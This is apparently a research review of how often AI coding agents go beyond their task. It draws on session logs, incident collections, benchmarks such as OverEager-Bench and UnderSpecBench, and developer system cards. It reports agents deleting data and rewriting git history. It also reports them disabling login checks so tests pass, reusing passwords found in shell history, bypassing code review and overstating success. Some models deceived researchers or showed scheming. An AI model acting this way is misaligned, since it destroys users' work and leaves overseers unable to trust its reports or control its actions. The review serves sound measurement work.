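The overall failure rate per message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, though some of the fall may come from the growing share of command-line sessions late in the period. Faulty code and wrong diagnoses made up a shrinking share of failures, while broken constraints and false self-reports made up a growing share. When Tang and colleagues analyzed editors and the command line separately, the rise in the share of broken constraints remained statistically significant in both. The rise in the share of false self-reports was not statistically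 significant in either, so it could partly reflect the move to the command line, where such reports are more common.

Broken constraints can make up a growing share of a falling total without becoming more frequent per session. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards working code, which a test can check, more than obedience to a developer's stated limits, which is harder to measure. That would explain the pattern, but there is no way to test it from the logs.

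### A base rate for damage that is hard to reverse

In 90.50% of episodes, the agent only wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust. In another 8.44%, it damaged code or systems in ways that were easy to undo. Eleven episodes (0.07%) were "hard to reverse", meaning that the changes needed substantial reconstruction or were effectively permanent.

20,574 sessions ÷ 11 episodes ≈ 1,870 sessions per episode

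A count as small as 11 could easily have been higher or lower by chance. If such episodes occur independently and at a constant rate (a Poisson distribution), the 95% confidence interval for the average count in a sample of this size is about 5.5 to 19.7, or roughly one episode per 3,750 sessions to one per 1,050. At the central estimate, a team of ten developers who each run five sessions a working day would see one such episode about every 37 working days.

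Few of the 11 resemble the PocketOS deletion. Tang and colleagues' examples include finalizing a software release without confirmation, rewriting a project's git history and deleting unsaved work, and downgrading core packages in an environment for training models. In the closest match, a developer wanted to let users log in without passwords. The agent changed the configuration of the cloud service that stored the user accounts, which recreated the store and, the developer wrote, destroyed existing user data. Later changes would have deleted the store again.

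That case also shows how hard the labels are to apply. It is labeled "broke a stated constraint", which the codebook limits to instructions the developer gave explicitly. But according to the accompanying description, the agent should have inferred this constraint once the data loss was visible.

#### How far the estimate could be off

Severity is the least reliable label in the study. Two researchers labeled 100 random episodes by hand, and the model's severity label matched their agreed answer in 64% of them. This test provides almost no evidence about the 11 serious episodes, because only 0.07% of episodes were serious and a random sample of 100 would rarely include one. Most of the disagreements were probably about whether a mistake had only wasted effort or had also done some easily repaired damage.

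Even so, a few mislabeled episodes could change the estimate a great deal. If 5% of the 1,361 episodes labeled as easily reversed damage were really hard to reverse, the hard-to-reverse total would rise from 11 to 79, or one per 260 sessions. Tang and colleagues repeated the analysis on 500 sessions with a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, and report only that hard-to-reverse cases stayed below 2% of episodes. That model found 362 episodes, so the number of hard-to-reverse cases could be anywhere from zero to seven, and seven would be one per 71 sessions. The main data also include about 147 episodes whose outcome the log does not show.

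Some damage never appears in the logs as a complaint. A developer may discover a missing table a week later, fix it without comment, or be too busy restoring backups to complain to the agent. SpecStory keeps its files in the project folder, so an agent that deletes the folder may also delete the record of the deletion.

The choice of projects probably matters most for judging production use. These developers published their chats in public repositories, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that private projects and internal company use are underrepresented. Many of the agents may have had no access to a production database. Serious damage could well be much more common in sessions where an agent holds live credentials, and pooling those with ordinary editing sessions would hide the difference.

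Most of these problems suggest that the true rate is higher than one per 1,870. Random mislabeling could also mean that it is lower, and a single afternoon can produce two episodes, as the user-account case nearly did. Failures cluster within projects. After a session with a breakdown, the next session in the same project had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without one. This clustering makes the 95% interval too narrow, even before accounting for labeling errors.

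Counting all damage to external systems, whether or not it was easy to undo, gives a somewhat more reliable figure for production work. There were 49 such episodes, about one per 420 sessions, including mistaken deployments and pushes to remote servers. Most were easy to reverse, but that depends largely on which system the agent is connected to.

### How much agent-written code survives

*SWE-chat* measures how much agent-produced code survives into commits, the saved changes that make up a project's history. The published figures differ because the collection has grown. The April 2026 release covers 6,000 sessions and reports 44.3%, rounded to 44% in its abstract. The current version, from September, covers almost 18,000 sessions and reports 59.4%. Baumann and colleagues state that both figures are the same measure, so 59.4% is the one to use.

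The researchers calculate the survival rate by replaying every edit an agent made, in order, tagging each line as the agent's or as already present, and comparing the result with what the developer committed. Developers deleted about 30% of the lines the agents produced, and agents overwrote about 8%. The paper also reports a higher survival rate, 65.4%, which excludes the lines that agents overwrote.

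Different developers with different habits could account for much of the 15-percentage-point rise since April, so the rise does not show that agents improved by that amount. Over the same months, the number of projects grew from 205 to 707, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%.

Survival is also an awkward measure of quality, because developers may delete good code after changing their minds or commit bad code without reading it. Baumann and colleagues found that survival was 65.0% in what they call vibe coding, where the agent writes more than 99% of the committed lines, and 55.9% in sessions where developer and agent both wrote code. The agents may have done better work in the vibe-coding sessions, or the developers may have looked less closely, and Baumann and colleagues say they can't tell which from the data. The question matters more now that vibe coding has grown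 from under 20% of sessions in February to over half in recent months.

Some of the worst sessions are missing because, when a developer abandons everything the agent produced, there is no commit and the log never enters the collection. A language model gave the captured sessions an average success score of 73 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the average would drop to about 66 if abandoned sessions, scored at zero, made up a tenth of the total. The collection is also unusual in that 16% of its sessions come from Entire.io's own project, whose developers make the logging tool.

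### Security flaws and unasked questions

To see whether the surviving code is safe, Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, a program that searches source code for known insecure patterns, on each project before and after every commit. They counted the new warnings.

| Who wrote the committed code | New warnings per 1,000 lines | Warnings fixed per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Human only | 0.12 | 0.04 |
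| Human and agent | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Agent, more than 99% | 0.47 | 0.08 |

Vibe-coded commits introduced about one warning per 2,100 lines, compared with about one per 8,300 for human-only commits. The warnings included SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into an input field, and command injection, which uses shell commands instead.

The difference is fourfold, but it is between different kinds of work by different people. Someone who lets an agent write a whole web application is producing the kind of code in which Semgrep finds such problems. The rates are also per line, and the overall rate, 0.13, is almost the same as the human-only rate, so vibe-coded lines must be a small part of the total. A few huge human commits, perhaps of data files or copied libraries, could therefore be lowering the human rate. A Semgrep warning also may not be an exploitable vulnerability.

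When developers wrote some of the agent-assisted code themselves, the rate of insecure code was close to the rate in human-written code. This may be because developers notice insecure code when they are paying attention, but it may also be because careful developers prefer to write some of the code themselves.

Claude Code stopped to ask a clarifying question, the most obvious way to avoid a misunderstanding, in only about 3% of turns. A turn is everything the agent does in response to one message. Users interrupted it in 4.5% of turns, often just as it had finished a plan and was about to carry it out, and objected afterwards in about 46%.

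A low rate of questions isn't necessarily a fault, since most turns take under half a minute and many requests are clear. But in Tang and colleagues' data, 44% of the episodes in which an agent misread the developer's intent began with a request that left something important open. When one developer asked for "pagination", for instance, the agent built a page that loads more items as the user scrolls, and the developer then asked how to get to the next page. A question would have taken a few seconds, and asking matters even more when the open point is which database to clear.

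The measured rate of pushback also depends heavily on how it is defined. Baumann and colleagues count an objection in 46% of Claude Code turns, while Tang and colleagues find 0.051 episodes per message on the command line, a ninth as many, in data that partly overlap. Baumann and colleagues include any message that corrects the agent or reports that something doesn't work. Tang and colleagues count only breakdowns that held the developer up and that the quotations support, and one breakdown can span many messages. Neither figure is wrong, and the same sessions could lead to both a headline that half of all agent work meets with pushback and one that serious failures are rare.

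### Merged changes, outages and very large rewrites

Teams usually review code before merging it into the main version of a project and releasing it to production, but agents sometimes skip this review. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis in which the Docent team at Transluce, an AI research lab, found severe "monitor evasion" in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions. In these sessions, an agent weakened or bypassed a check on its own work without permission, for example by merging a change into the main version or disabling tests. The Docent team also found that agents severely overstated their success in 1.8% of sessions.

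Severe evasion occurred in one session in 53 (1.9%), far more often than hard-to-reverse damage. Much of the gap comes from the definition, because the Transluce team also called a case severe if the conduct was flagrant, whatever its consequences. Almost half of the evasion cases came from one user, whose sessions contained explicit rules about code review. Many other sessions had no review step for an agent to skip, so the rate among projects with such rules may be well above 1.9%.

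Evidence that links agent-written code to later outages is much weaker. SWE-chat tracks code only up to the commit, so it does not capture a flaw that brings down a service a month later. Incident collections record outages, but not how many agent-written changes ran in production without incident. The cause of the Kiro interruption at Amazon is also still disputed.

Agents have also completed very large projects that went into use. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a program for running JavaScript with about 535,000 lines of code, to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), one engineer did most of this work with a team's support, spent about $120,000 on AI,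 and estimated the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

These projects show that coding agents can be trusted with some large changes, but the conditions were close to ideal. In a rewrite, the old program shows exactly what the new one should do, so the agent has much less to guess about intent. Engineers can compare the two versions before switching over and go back to the old one if the new one fails. None of these protections exist when an agent deletes a storage volume. People also tend to write about the rewrites that worked, so these accounts are biased toward success, just as accounts of disasters are biased toward failure. Nobody has published a count of large rewrites that teams abandoned.

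### How incident collections are built

Several organizations collect reports of AI incidents from news stories and social media. Their totals are large and rising, and journalists often quote them as if they measured how dangerous agents are.

*Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the OECD identifies incidents from news coverage. A commercial news service gathers more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then classify the events that involve AI as incidents if harm occurred, hazards if it plausibly could have, or neither. Another model writes a title and summary from up to three articles and tries to merge duplicates. The OECD does not check the articles independently and acknowledges that the monitor probably covers only a subset of incidents. Articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely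 to be entered as a separate event, so a story with continuing coverage can count more than once.

The OECD's monitor lists about 17,991 incidents and hazards, ranging from deepfakes to self-driving cars. The OECD also shows incidents as a share of all AI events in the news, and that share has declined. This improves on a raw count, but a month with many product launches would lower the share and make AI look safer.

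*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) deals more directly with coding agents. Halamish and Tokarev work for Cyera, which sells data-security software and promotes its product for controlling AI agents in a series of posts that includes *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026). They gathered 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, drawing on the OECD's monitor, the AI Incident Database, the security press and online forums. Claude Opus 4.7 sorted the records, and the researchers reviewed the results by hand. They kept 344 cases, of which 188 involved no outside attacker.

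The largest group of these cases is 65 deletions of data or code, overwhelmingly by coding agents. Another 30 are disruptions of services or physical systems, including robotaxis stranding passengers. The categories add up to 218, not 188, and Halamish and Tokarev do not explain the difference. They also write that all 188 cases involved corporate production environments, but some of their examples look personal. In one, a user's Claude Code session moved about 1,446 units of a digital currency between trading accounts. In another, a user reported losing much of a Windows drive. In their summary of PocketOS, published a month after Railway had recovered the data, they still write that some of it was permanently lost.

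They found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp increase from December. They connect the increase with the spread of coding agents in companies, which is plausible, and also believe that many incidents stay hidden. Both could be true even if the risk per session fell. If ten times as many people use agents and each session is half as dangerous, the number of incidents still grows fivefold.

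For *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research institute, collected more than 183,000 conversations and command-line sessions that people had posted on X between October 2025 and March 2026. They searched for scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its users don't share, and identified 698 related incidents, or about one in 260. Because people post the sessions that surprise or anger them, this figure describes what gets posted and can't be used as the rate of scheming in ordinary use.

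Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to account for growing attention. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, which makes it less likely that increased discussion alone explains the rise. The comparison doesn't account for growth in the use of agents, which may have been faster than either. The Centre's newer tracker recorded over 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly double the June figure, according to the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). These include agents that lied or ignored instructions as well as some that escaped their users' control, so the total doesn't show how often agents destroyed data.

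The collections also draw on one another, so adding them together would count some events twice. Cyera used the OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database. Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that the database gained 148 entries between May and July 2026. The OECD's monitor lists the Centre's study of nearly 700 incidents as a separate incident, titled *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026).

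Company surveys measure how many companies have seen a problem, not how often it occurs per session. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a result from the research firm EMA. A company counts toward the 65% whether it saw this once or every day, and a company that runs more sessions has more chances to see it. At the rate of overreach in Tang and colleagues' logs, a company would have a 65% chance of at least one case after 13 sessions. For hard-to-reverse damage, which occurred once per 1,870 sessions, a company would reach the same chance in fewer than 2,000 sessions.

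The companies that run the agents know how many sessions there are. *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, by Liu, Qiu and colleagues, studied GitHub Copilot's computing load using a June 2026 sample of 13 million sessions by 3.2 million users. If hard-to-reverse damage occurred there as often as in the public logs, the sample would include about 7,000 cases, most of them probably smaller than a lost database. Cyera's researchers found 65 public reports of deletions in almost three years. The rate in the public logs may not apply to Copilot's users, but it would have to be more than a hundred times too high for the public reports to be close to complete.

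## Controlled tests of whether agents stay within their task

In a controlled test, researchers decide beforehand what a request permits, give the same request to several agents and record everything the agents do. This catches violations that are missing from the session logs because a developer would have missed them or let them pass. But the researchers choose the situations, so the violation rates depend heavily on how much those situations encourage violations.

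Two benchmarks from 2026 test coding agents on harmless requests with no attacker. OverEager-Bench (Qu et al., May) measures how often agents do more than the user asked. UnderSpecBench (Ji et al., July) measures what agents do when a request leaves something out.

### What OverEager-Bench counts as out of scope

Qu and colleagues call an out-of-scope action "overeager" and define it formally. Let A be the set of actions that the user's prompt authorizes, explicitly or implicitly. An action *op* is overeager if

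op ∉ A and (W(op) ≠ ∅ or R(op) ∩ S ≠ ∅)

W(op) is everything the action changes on the machine, including files, running processes, network connections and git history. R(op) is everything it reads, and S is a list of sensitive locations fixed in advance, such as the folder that holds login keys and the shell command history. Opening an ordinary file without permission therefore doesn't count as a violation, but opening a stored key does. An agent that only writes that it would like to delete a folder has not committed a violation.

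The definition doesn't specify how to determine A, which is the hard part. The researchers do this separately for each scenario by writing "traps", rules that a program can check after the run. In the clean-up scenario above, deleting the two pieces of trash completes the task. Deleting `.env.old`, the only copy of the production credentials, triggers a trap labeled critical, the highest severity. Given a short version of the request, Claude Code running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model deleted all five files. This triggered three traps, but the run still passed the task-completion check because the trash was gone.

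In one scenario that involves no deletion, a user asks the agent to fix a test that fails with the message "unauthorized". Claude Code made the test pass by rewriting the login check to let everyone through, and left a comment that an "authentication check would go here". In another, the user asks for a deployment to staging. The agent searched the shell history for an old database password, saved it in a settings file and deployed successfully, much as the PocketOS agent used a token it had come across.

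### How scenarios get in and how actions are logged

Qu and colleagues started with 101 hand-written scenarios in 24 categories, and a program made five variants of each. The variants differed in the wording of the request, the layout of the folder, the number of distracting files, the choice of traps and how clearly the prompt marked the limits. A variant entered the benchmark only if it was well formed, every trap was reachable, and the task could be completed without triggering any of them.

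The researchers also specified three scripted ways of playing each scenario, which they call cautious, moderate and overeager. If T is the set of traps that a script springs, the scenario had to satisfy

T(cautious) ⊆ T(moderate) ⊆ T(overeager), with T(cautious) ≠ T(overeager)

A scenario can't distinguish between agents if careful and reckless behavior spring the same traps. Qu and colleagues test for this with scripts of both kinds of behavior, and they present the check as a main contribution of their method. Of 505 candidate scenarios, 500 passed and the other five were duplicates, so the check itself rejected none. It confirms that the traps respond to the scripts, but it can't show that the scenarios resemble ordinary work or would lead a real agent into the traps. In a repeat of the experiment, no agent sprang a trap in four of the 24 categories.

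A small program placed in front of 31 sensitive shell commands, including `rm` and `git`, records each use. Agents can also read and edit files with built-in tools that bypass the shell, so a second program records the agent's own stream of events. The researchers also compare every file before and after the run. Fixed rules, rather than a language model, then determine whether the agent triggered a trap, so anyone with the records can score them again.

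The rules tend to flag too many runs. Two people reviewed 50 runs, 25 of which the rules had flagged. One reviewer judged 15 of the 50 overeager, and the other judged 19 overeager. They agreed on 44 of the 50, which implies that only 14 runs were overeager according to both. Qu and colleagues report a precision of 76%, meaning that 19 of the 25 flags were correct. Precision would fall to 56% if a flag counted as correct only when both reviewers judged the run overeager. The rules flagged every run that either reviewer judged overeager.

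According to the paper, the false alarms come from a single category, which covers files that change after a program checks them but before it uses them. That category accounts for 13% to 22% of the flagged runs in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. If no other category is faulty, the published rates are too high by at most about a fifth.

### What happens when the prompt states the limits

Qu and colleagues wrote two versions of the prompt for each of 76 scenarios. The two versions differ only in a block headed "Scope of consent", which states what the agent may do. They ran both versions in Claude Code with three models.

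| Model running in Claude Code | Overeager with the scope stated | Overeager without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The first row shows the paper's main result, a rise from 0 to 13 of the 76 scenarios. This result applies to Claude Code only as a harness, because the model, GLM-4.6, is another company's. With Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, the count rose from 3 to 12.

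A test that spells out the limits therefore mainly measures whether an agent obeys listed limits, which users seldom provide. Someone who asks an agent to tidy a folder expects it to work out that it shouldn't delete the only copy of a password. An agent could pass every item on a test with stated limits and still overstep in one of six ordinary requests, so a perfect score is hard to interpret without seeing the prompts.

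The general effect of a scope statement is less certain. The researchers chose the 76 scenarios by hand. When they generated that set again with a different random seed, MiniMax-M2.7 without the statement overstepped in 6.6% of scenarios instead of 21.1%. In the full set of 500, where the clarity of the limits varies along with four other features, GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4% of scenarios with no stated limits and 11.8% of those with explicit ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

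The paired comparison is the better test of cause because the two versions are otherwise identical and all three models moved in the same direction. But a developer would probably gain far less than 17 points by adding a sentence about scope to everyday requests. Agents also exceed explicit limits in some runs. In one, the prompt marked what was out of scope, and the agent still deleted a folder containing a README marked "do not delete" and a file the company needed for compliance.

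### Permissive harnesses compared with OpenHands

The full benchmark covers 15 combinations of harness and model, with about 7,500 runs. Three models ran in all four harnesses.

| Harness | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
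| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

Qu and colleagues describe the first three harnesses as permissive and OpenHands, an open-source harness, as asking before it continues. Overeager rates range from 5.4% to 27.7% in the permissive group and from 0.2% to 4.5% in OpenHands. The OpenHands agents also finished slightly more of their tasks, so their lower rates did not come from doing less work.

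The researchers switched off confirmation prompts in OpenHands, Claude Code and Codex, so nobody was approving or rejecting individual actions. The experiment therefore doesn't show that asking the user prevents violations. Something else about OpenHands must explain at least part of the difference, possibly the standing instructions that the harness gives the model or the way it ends a turn. The experiment doesn't test these separately.

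The advantage also disappears in the scenarios closest to the deletion incidents. The breakdown by category implies that GLM-4.6 overstepped in 10 of 25 clean-up scenarios in OpenHands and in two of 25 in Claude Code. The samples are small, but a team that wants an agent to delete old files should not rely on the overall ranking.

The 27.7% for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 needs particular caution. A run fails the benchmark's safety gate only if it contains a critical violation. For this pairing, 8.8% of runs failed, which would be 44 of 500, but the paper lists only 14 critical violations. The two figures can't both be right for 500 runs. Without this pairing, the permissive range would end at 16.9%, for Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro, still well above any rate in OpenHands.

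### Which missing information leads to violations

UnderSpecBench starts from 69 routine jobs in software operations, such as deleting stale branches, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. Each job has a basis in a documented incident, a known vulnerability or a tool's documentation. Ji and colleagues then vary the wording of the request in three ways:

- Intent: how clearly the request describes the operation, in four levels.
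- Target: how precisely it identifies the object, in four levels, from a full unique name to a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several candidates.
- Blast radius: whether it places the job on a contained system or on a shared or production system, in two levels.

That gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each job, or 2,208 prompts. The files, the tools and the correct action stay the same across the 32 versions, so differences in behavior must come from the wording or chance. The agents work without confirmation prompts in a container cut off from outside networks. Git is the real program, but heavier systems such as kubectl, which manages groups of servers, are simulated.

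After each run, a program compares the system's state with its starting state. It records whether the agent changed the intended object, changed the wrong one, or used a broader or more destructive operation than the job needed. Ji and colleagues count the last two as overstepping.

#### The denominator behind the headline rate

Agents violated at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, and in 27.0% to 46.3% of all scored runs. The abstract gives the first range as a share "of runs", but the body of the paper specifies that it excludes runs in which the agent did not act.

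| Harness and model | Runs in which the agent acted | Overstepped, share of all runs | Overstepped, share of runs with action |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 27.9% | 58% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 58% | 32.2% | 56% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83% | 46.3% | 56% |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 27.0% | 56% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48% | 32.6% | 68% |

Which agent looks worst depends on whether overstepping is measured across all runs or only those in which the agent acted. DeepSeek-v4, running in the open-source harness OpenCode, oversteps in the largest share of all runs because it almost always acts. Among runs in which the agent acted, Codex with Codex-5.1-mini has the highest rate of overstepping. The share of all runs is more useful for a team that plans to give an agent vague requests, because an agent that stops and asks has done no damage.

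The figures in this table are consistent with one another. The paper's separate "under completion" rate does not fit its definition, since adding it to the other outcomes gives more than 100%.

#### The effect of each kind of gap

The next table compares the clearest and vaguest wordings for intent and target, and the contained and shared systems for blast radius. The last three columns cover only runs in which the agent acted.

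| What varied | Agent acted | Did only the intended action | Wrong target | Too broad or destructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 70.9% → 59.5% | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% | 31.4% → 87.0% |
| Intent | 72.3% → 58.5% | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% | 47.3% → 66.3% |
| Blast radius | 65.5% → 64.0% | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% | 54.9% → 54.3% |

Unclear targets do by far the most harm, partly because of how the runs are scored. If a phrase fits several objects and only one counts as correct, most agents that act will fail. It is more revealing that agents still acted in 59.5% of the runs with the vaguest targets, when they could have asked which object the user meant.

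Naming the target does not fully solve the problem either. When requests gave the target's full, unique name, about a third of the runs in which the agent acted still went beyond the intended change. Some of those requests were vague about intent, which may explain some of the errors.

A hint that the job touched a shared or production system made almost no difference. Agents acted about as often and made about as many mistakes, and refusals rose only from 0.5% to 1.0% of runs. This is worrying because an experienced operator slows down before changing production. The test is a little weak, however. Only the wording changed, so an agent that inspected the system would have found the same one in both versions. Ji and colleagues also note that two levels make a weaker contrast than four.

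Similarly, the agents asked questions more often as the target became less clear, but not as the stakes rose. Haiku 4.5 asked the user a question in 38% to 45% of runs, depending on the harness, and DeepSeek-v4 did so in 1.7%.

#### Where the violations concentrate

How often agents acted too broadly varied widely with the kind of job. Ji and colleagues divide the 69 jobs into nine areas. In the seven areas where a job usually changes one self-contained object, such as a branch or a stored file, agents acted too broadly in 14.4% to 37.6% of runs. The rate was 59.8% for deployment and traffic control, and 77.2% for infrastructure, capacity and monitoring.

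Ji and colleagues attribute this to the shared mechanisms in the last two areas. Changing a routing rule or an alert setting can affect services outside the request, so an agent can overstep even when it has found the right object. This explanation is plausible, and it would matter for production access because operations work consists largely of such changes. But these two areas also depend most on simulated tools, so the simulation may contribute. The paper lists seven jobs as the basis for the 77.2% in one place and three in another.

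Most of the models in both benchmarks are small or no longer current. UnderSpecBench uses Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, the small models in their families, and the newest Anthropic model in OverEager-Bench is Sonnet 4.6. The effect of an unclear target may well persist in stronger models, since greater skill can't supply a fact missing from the request. The rates, however, could have changed considerably.

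### Risky shortcuts and ignored warnings

*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 somewhat stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on 716 tasks in simulated project folders. In 186 of these tasks, the request is ordinary, nobody has planted anything malicious, and the agent can choose between a safe method and a risky one, such as applying a targeted change to a database or resetting the whole database. On these 186 tasks, the models took a harmful action in 68.3% of runs on average, with Opus 4.6 at 60.2% and GPT-5.4 at 60.6%.

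In another 241 tasks, a README, code comment or similar text in the project shows that the requested step would be unsafe there. These warnings appear only in files that the agent has to find and read, and the models seldom changed what they did because of them. The average rate was higher still, at 82.5%, with 63.1% for Opus 4.6.

Several scoring choices push these rates up. Hu and colleagues exclude runs in which the model failed harmlessly or refused even though a safe method existed. Opus 4.6's published rate over the whole benchmark, including tasks with planted instructions, is 54.7%, but counting those runs would lower it to about 47%. Recommending a harmful step counts as a violation even if the agent doesn't carry it out. A language model also reviews each run and can add violations that the fixed rules missed, but it can't remove any that the rules found.

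Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both had an attack success rate of 0.0% on two older, established tests that plant malicious instructions in an agent's tools. Resisting an attacker's instructions is evidently a different ability from choosing a careful method for a legitimate request, so a good score on these tests is poor evidence that an agent will choose careful methods.

*AgentS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar figure, with unsafe behavior in 68.0% of 6,560 runs. But each of its 328 cases contains planted adversarial content, so the figure measures vulnerability to attack and should not be compared with the other rates as a measure of overreach.

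In 97.4% of their unsafe runs, the agent also delivered what the user had asked for, so a user who checked only the finished document could have overlooked the unsafe actions. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents a benchmark of harmless requests that scores whether the agent did the task separately from whether it changed anything without authorization.

### What developers report from their own tests

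OpenAI and Anthropic both report on destructive or unauthorized behavior when they release a model, mostly by comparing it with an earlier one. OpenAI writes in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, that the model is "significantly less likely" than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office settings. OpenAI's *safety overview gpt 6 astra* lists unauthorized transactions, data loss and excessive access as examples.

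However, the comparison is with Sol, a weak predecessor. A commentary on the system card, *gpt 6 astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, describes Sol as "a lot worse" in this respect than Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, so Astra could have improved considerably without overtaking them. OpenAI also monitors Astra in use, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). The monitoring system checks an agent's reasoning and actions for signs that the agent is operating outside the user's instructions, such as destructive changes that nobody requested, and can pause or stop the activity.

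Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes "reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals". Anthropic's researchers examined the model's internal activity and concluded that the model was aware, while acting, that such actions were transgressive. If that is right, better knowledge of the rules would not prevent these cases. Inferring awareness from internal activity is uncertain, but it is better evidence than an apology the model writes afterwards.

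According to the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored in actual use. It judged that these actions were aimed at finishing the user's task and not at any independent goal. During external testing, Mythos 5.1 once read files outside its sandbox, which Anthropic rated as low severity.

Outsiders can't easily compare these results because each developer chooses its own scenarios, thresholds and baseline. Saying that one model is safer than another also doesn't show how often either one goes outside its task. The tests are most useful for tracking one company's models over time, provided the company doesn't change them.

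#### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and attempted actions beyond the scope of its tasks, according to a summary by Gangwar (2026), *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites The New York Times for the cancellation.

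The decision shows that release tests can stop a product. OpenAI's *path to astra* explains that the company had already made stronger protections against unauthorized actions part of its preparations for the previous model. The episode also shows that progress in preventing such actions can reverse. GPT-6 Astra had improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, but its successor, which people expected to be much better at working without human help, fell short within the same month. Teams that have tested one version of a model can't assume the next will be at least as careful.

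Frequency is harder to infer because the reported faults include deception as well as overreach, and a company might withhold a model over a few severe cases or many mild ones.

### Why test rates are so much higher than field rates

In the session logs that Tang and colleagues studied, agents did damage that was hard to reverse about once per 1,870 sessions. In the benchmarks, agents committed violations in anywhere from a few percent of runs to more than half. These figures are compatible because they count different events in different situations.

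All the benchmark scenarios give the agent an opportunity to overstep its task. OverEager-Bench includes a scenario only if an agent can reach its traps, and three quarters of the prompts in UnderSpecBench do not fully identify the target. In ordinary work, a developer may go days without asking an agent to do anything near an irreplaceable file. The test rates estimate how often agents overstep once such a situation arises, while the field rates also reflect how rarely these situations arise.

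The benchmarks also count many minor violations. UnderSpecBench includes jobs such as labeling an issue or moving a card on a project board, and moving the wrong card counts as a violation, just as changing the wrong production route does. OverEager-Bench does grade severity, and it labels many of its violations critical. With Claude Code and GLM-4.6, 12.8% of runs were overeager and 7.4% included a critical violation. But in the category breakdown, clean-up and data-destruction scenarios account for only 62 of 301 critical violations. Many of the others involve changed settings or weakened login checks, which a developer can usually reverse.

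A rough calculation shows how the test and field rates could be consistent. Assume an agent commits a critical violation in 7.4% of sessions that contain a trap like those in OverEager-Bench, and every such violation is hard to reverse. If about one session in 140 contained such a trap, the result would match the field rate of one in 1,870. Nobody has measured how common these situations are, so this is only an illustration, but one in 140 is not implausible.

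Comparing similar events narrows the gap but does not close it. The average overreach rate across OverEager-Bench is 10.8% per run, and each run contains one request. Developers in the logs complained of overreach at a similar rate, about once per 13 sessions, but a session usually contains many requests. On the command line, complaints in the logs work out to about one per 250 developer messages, or 0.4%. The benchmark's rate per request is therefore about 27 times as high.

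Some of the remaining difference comes from violations that no developer objected to, which are included in the benchmark results but not in the log counts. Developers in the field can also interrupt an agent or reject a command, while the benchmark agents ran unsupervised.

Other features of the tests may make them too lenient. Most OverEager-Bench runs had a five-minute limit and involved a single request, so they can't reproduce a long session in which an early instruction drops out of the agent's context. The tests also use fake credentials and imitation production systems. Ji and colleagues warn against using their rates to predict incidents in deployments where people approve the agent's actions, and the same caution applies to the other benchmarks. An agent that oversteps twice as often as another under identical test conditions may well do so in production too, but neither agent's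 rate can predict how many incidents a company will have.

The unit of measurement matters as much for the developers' own figures. Anthropic's rate of under 0.01% is per completion, or single reply from the model, and a coding session can involve hundreds of completions. If unwanted actions occurred independently at exactly 0.01% per completion, about 1% of 100-completion sessions would contain at least one.

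## Measurements of consistency over repeated runs

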